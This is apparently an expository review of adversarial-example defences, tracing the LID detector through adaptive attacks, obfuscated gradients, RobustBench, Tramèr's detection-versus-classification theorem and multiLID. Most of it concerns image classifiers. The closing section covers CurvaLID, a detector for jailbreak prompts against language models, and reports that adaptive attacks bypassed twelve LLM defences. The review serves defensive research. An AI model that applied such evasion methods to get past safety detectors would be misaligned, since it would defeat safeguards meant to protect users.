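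| Method | Data set | Distortion bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel value as a string of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Compressing or reassembling the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2, normalised) | 0% |
| Switching off activations at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
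| Moving the image toward more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Replacing the image with a generator's closest output | MNIST | 0.005 (L2, normalised) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with a second network's examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

Some of these defences contain a step without a usable gradient, such as coding pixel values as bits. Athalye and colleagues ran such a defence unchanged but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The paper that proposed the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible", but averaging cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

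In adversarial training, the designers craft adversarial examples against the network throughout training and teach it to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in this defence and could not refute the designers' claims. Their attacks succeeded about half the time, as expected against a partly robust network. Adding another defence could even make the network less robust. A network that combined adversarial training with the bit coding kept only 30% accuracy at the same bound.

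### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack failed because its search got stuck, not because there were no adversarial examples to find. The LID paper's own experiments clearly produced one of these results and nearly produced another.

- An attack with no distortion limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. The failed adaptive attack on LID is the clear case.
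- A larger distortion bound doesn't bring more success. Ma and colleagues didn't vary a bound, but their attack could give the distance almost no weight, and it still failed.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradients, do better than white-box attacks. The LID paper has no black-box results. The later high-confidence attack revealed a similar anomaly, because an attacker who ignored the detector did better than one who targeted it.
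- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector did much worse against the one-step fast gradient method than against the 50-step attack. This looks like the warning sign but is weak evidence, since neither attack was trying to evade the detector.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound. The LID paper reports no such search.

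### What a good test requires

Athalye and colleagues advise designers to start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. It should assume that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It should not rely on limits to the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Ma and colleagues specified a white-box setting for their adaptive attack, but they gave no distortion bound or range of attack confidence within which the detector should work.

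Claims should also be specific enough to refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. The LID paper instead claimed robustness to one named attack, so readers couldn't tell what result from another attack would contradict it. The paper was still easier to test than most, because Ma and colleagues gave Athalye and colleagues a trained detector and had released their complete source code, which was true of only four of the nine papers.

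Designers must next test the finished defence with an adaptive attack, and with a new one whenever they change the defence. Unlike many designers at the time, Ma and colleagues ran such an attack, but they misinterpreted its failure.

Finally, designers who run several attacks should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose that two attacks each fool a network on half of the images, but on different halves. The network has 50% accuracy against either attack alone and 0% against an attacker who tries both. In symbols, if f(a(x)) is 1 when the network withstands attack a on image x and 0 otherwise, the number to report is

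meanₓ minₐ f(a(x)), not minₐ meanₓ f(a(x)).

The LID paper gives a separate AUC for each of its five attacks, and its main comparison uses a different detector for each attack. Those scores are not enough to calculate how many images would get past a single detector if the attacker tried all five attacks and kept the best result.

### Adaptive tests that fell short

Designers soon began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure.

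Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The LID paper is an early example, since its adaptive attack was a modified version of the one against kernel density. Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks whose loss functions were a poor guide to success. Even if an attacker found an image that minimised the loss, the defence could still detect it. A loss that penalises the LID of only one layer has this flaw when the detector uses 26 layers.

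One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the logits change. Carlini-Wagner examples are less stable under noise than ordinary images, while attacks that push further into the wrong class produce examples that are too stable. Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered an image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17% at ε = 8/255, and averaging over the noise brought it to 0%.

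The same trick should work against LID, because the LID estimates depend only on an image's activations. If an altered image's activations at some layer match those of a real truck, the image gets the truck's estimates at that layer and every later one. On CIFAR-10, only the late layers carried a useful signal. The attacker would not need a gradient through the nearest neighbours, which is what made the original attack get stuck.

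Complexity gave little protection. Another of the thirteen defences combined several models, four loss terms and a detection step, and its designers had tried attacking all the parts at once and failed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one loss term had much effect. They attacked that term, evaded the detection step by making the class scores of their adversarial images match those of ordinary images, and cut accuracy to 1%. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own attack.

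RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, automates the testing but restricts what designers can enter. A classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the designs that obfuscate gradients. The benchmark runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that survived the previous attacks. An image counts as a success for the classifier only if all four attacks fail on it.

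### Is detection easier than classification?

Detectors had no comparable benchmark. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial examples is closely linked to classifying them correctly, though many researchers had assumed that detection was easier. Suppose a system labels an ordinary image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. One can use this system to build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 without rejecting any.

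The new classifier keeps the system's label if the system accepts the altered image. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the system does accept, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists, because the original is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the system accepts only images that it labels correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

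This gives a quick way to check whether a detector's claim is plausible, by looking up how well the best classifiers do at half the claimed distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, including LID, implied a classifier far more robust than any known. On MNIST, he took LID's results to mean at least 99% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.2, while the best robust classifier reached 72% at 2.1.

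That reading is too harsh on the LID paper. The distance of 4.2 matches the average change that the Carlini-Wagner attack made on MNIST, but Ma and colleagues did not claim to withstand every attack within that distance. Tramèr also explicitly treats results against particular attacks as estimates of the worst case. Still, anyone who took the LID scores as evidence of general robustness was implicitly accepting a breakthrough in classification too.

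The theorem's classifier exists in principle, but it is usually impractical for neural networks because its search for an acceptable nearby image is intractable. A good detector might therefore exist without making robust classification practical. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classification, and his construction needs no extra data. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones. He presents this as evidence, not proof.

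The proof also requires a distance measure under which going via a third point is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of the size of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region that the attacker may change freely, doesn't satisfy this condition. The theorem concerns detectors that hold against every attack within ε, so it doesn't rule out a detector that reliably catches weaker attackers.

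Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the prediction well. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and a detector has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255. At present, detection therefore handles changes about twice as large at similar accuracy, which is the advantage the theorem allows.

### Later theory about LID

Research on LID continued, though with less of this kind of testing. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to supply the missing theory of why an attack should raise LID. They considered an ordinary image, its altered version at distance s, and a reference image at distance y from the altered version. If F is the distribution of distances from the altered version, its LID lies between two bounds:

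ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID ≤ ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s − η),

where η is a small positive number and the data set is large enough. Apart from η, this is the formula that recovers a dimension from two balls around the same centre. One ball reaches the original image and the other reaches the reference image.

Weerasinghe and colleagues concluded that larger changes go with a higher LID. The formula alone doesn't establish this. As s grows toward y, the denominator shrinks, which raises the bounds, but the numerator also shrinks because F(s) approaches F(y), so the net effect depends on the data.

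Weerasinghe and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and its bounds on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, moving each image in the direction of a gradient-based attack. Both the bounds and the LID estimates rose with the size of the change. But the changes ranged up to 2.5 times the distance between the original and the reference image, and the bounds became numerically unstable when the changes were close to zero. The researchers argued that real attacks would not make changes that small.

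They often are in pixel space, as the Carlini-Wagner changes to CIFAR-10 images show. The experiment also used raw pixels, which had given the original LID detector no useful signal on CIFAR-10. Because the experiment didn't include a detector, it can't show whether high-confidence or adaptive attacks would evade one.

### A detector with perfect scores

*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) introduced multiLID, a detector that keeps more of the information in the neighbour distances than the LID estimate does. Very different neighbourhoods can have the same LID estimate. For instance, neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 give an estimate of about 1.0, and so do three neighbours at 0.26 and one at 1.0. MultiLID uses the logarithm of each distance ratio as a separate input instead of averaging them, so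 with 20 neighbours and 13 layers, an image yields 260 numbers instead of 13. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image.

Lorenz and colleagues tested it against six attacks on five combinations of network and data set, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The AUC was 100% in all thirty cases. The original LID detector did much worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though it had been trained on that attack. On one type of network, its AUC was 91% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on ImageNet.

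So the original detector could fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The number of classes may be part of the reason. A minibatch of 100 images contains only about one from each CIFAR-100 class, so an ordinary image has few or no close neighbours from its own class, and its LID estimate may look much like that of an image that lies between classes.

Thirty perfect scores are also a reason to check that the two groups of images differ only in the attack. The minibatch could introduce another difference, because it includes the clean images but not their attacked copies. Even with the smallest distance discarded, as in Ma's code, a detector that uses every distance separately could pick up a slight remaining difference. This possibility is not evidence of an error.

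The tests include some strong attacks. Projected gradient descent, one of the six, keeps increasing the network's error within its distortion bound, so the network probably misclassifies many of its examples with high confidence. MultiLID detected these examples after training on the same attack. Lorenz and colleagues also varied the distortion bound for a related attack, and the random forest remained accurate at every bound they tried. But they did not report a test of the Carlini-Wagner attack at different confidence levels.

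They also did not report an attack designed to evade multiLID. They wrote that they did not claim to have solved the problem, since they had evaluated each attack separately and with fixed settings, and that robustness to attackers who disguise their examples still needed verification. Detectors trained on one attack also failed to transfer to some others, for example between the fast gradient and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet. Adaptive tests of multiLID will have to avoid the trap of 2018, because a random forest has no useful gradient and an ordinary gradient attack would fail for that reason alone. An attack that matches the activations of a real image would avoid this problem.

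*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applies multiLID to a different task, recognising AI-generated images, using 10 neighbours and 8 layers.

### From images to prompts

In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied LID to adversarial prompts, which get a language model to produce harmful output despite its safety training. They first computed LID for individual words, but the values were similar for benign and adversarial prompts because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. They then trained a small network to distinguish four collections of benign prompts, and used its activations to represent each prompt as a single point.

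At this level, the average LID score was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. The published formula multiplies the estimate by the number of neighbours, so these scores are not ordinary dimensions. The detector combines the score with a measure of how sharply the meaning changes from one word to the next. On 2,519 prompts, it caught all the adversarial ones and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the benign ones. If one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms for each one it caught. When Yung and colleagues trained the final stage without adversarial prompts, accuracy fell to around 90%.

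The benign and adversarial prompts in the main experiment came from different collections, so the detector may partly recognise where a prompt came from. The adversarial prompts were also taken from existing collections whose makers had not tried to evade this detector, so the experiment was an oblivious test, like the first tests of LID on images. Such tests are weak evidence of how a detector performs against attackers who adapt to it. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by bypassing 12 recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.
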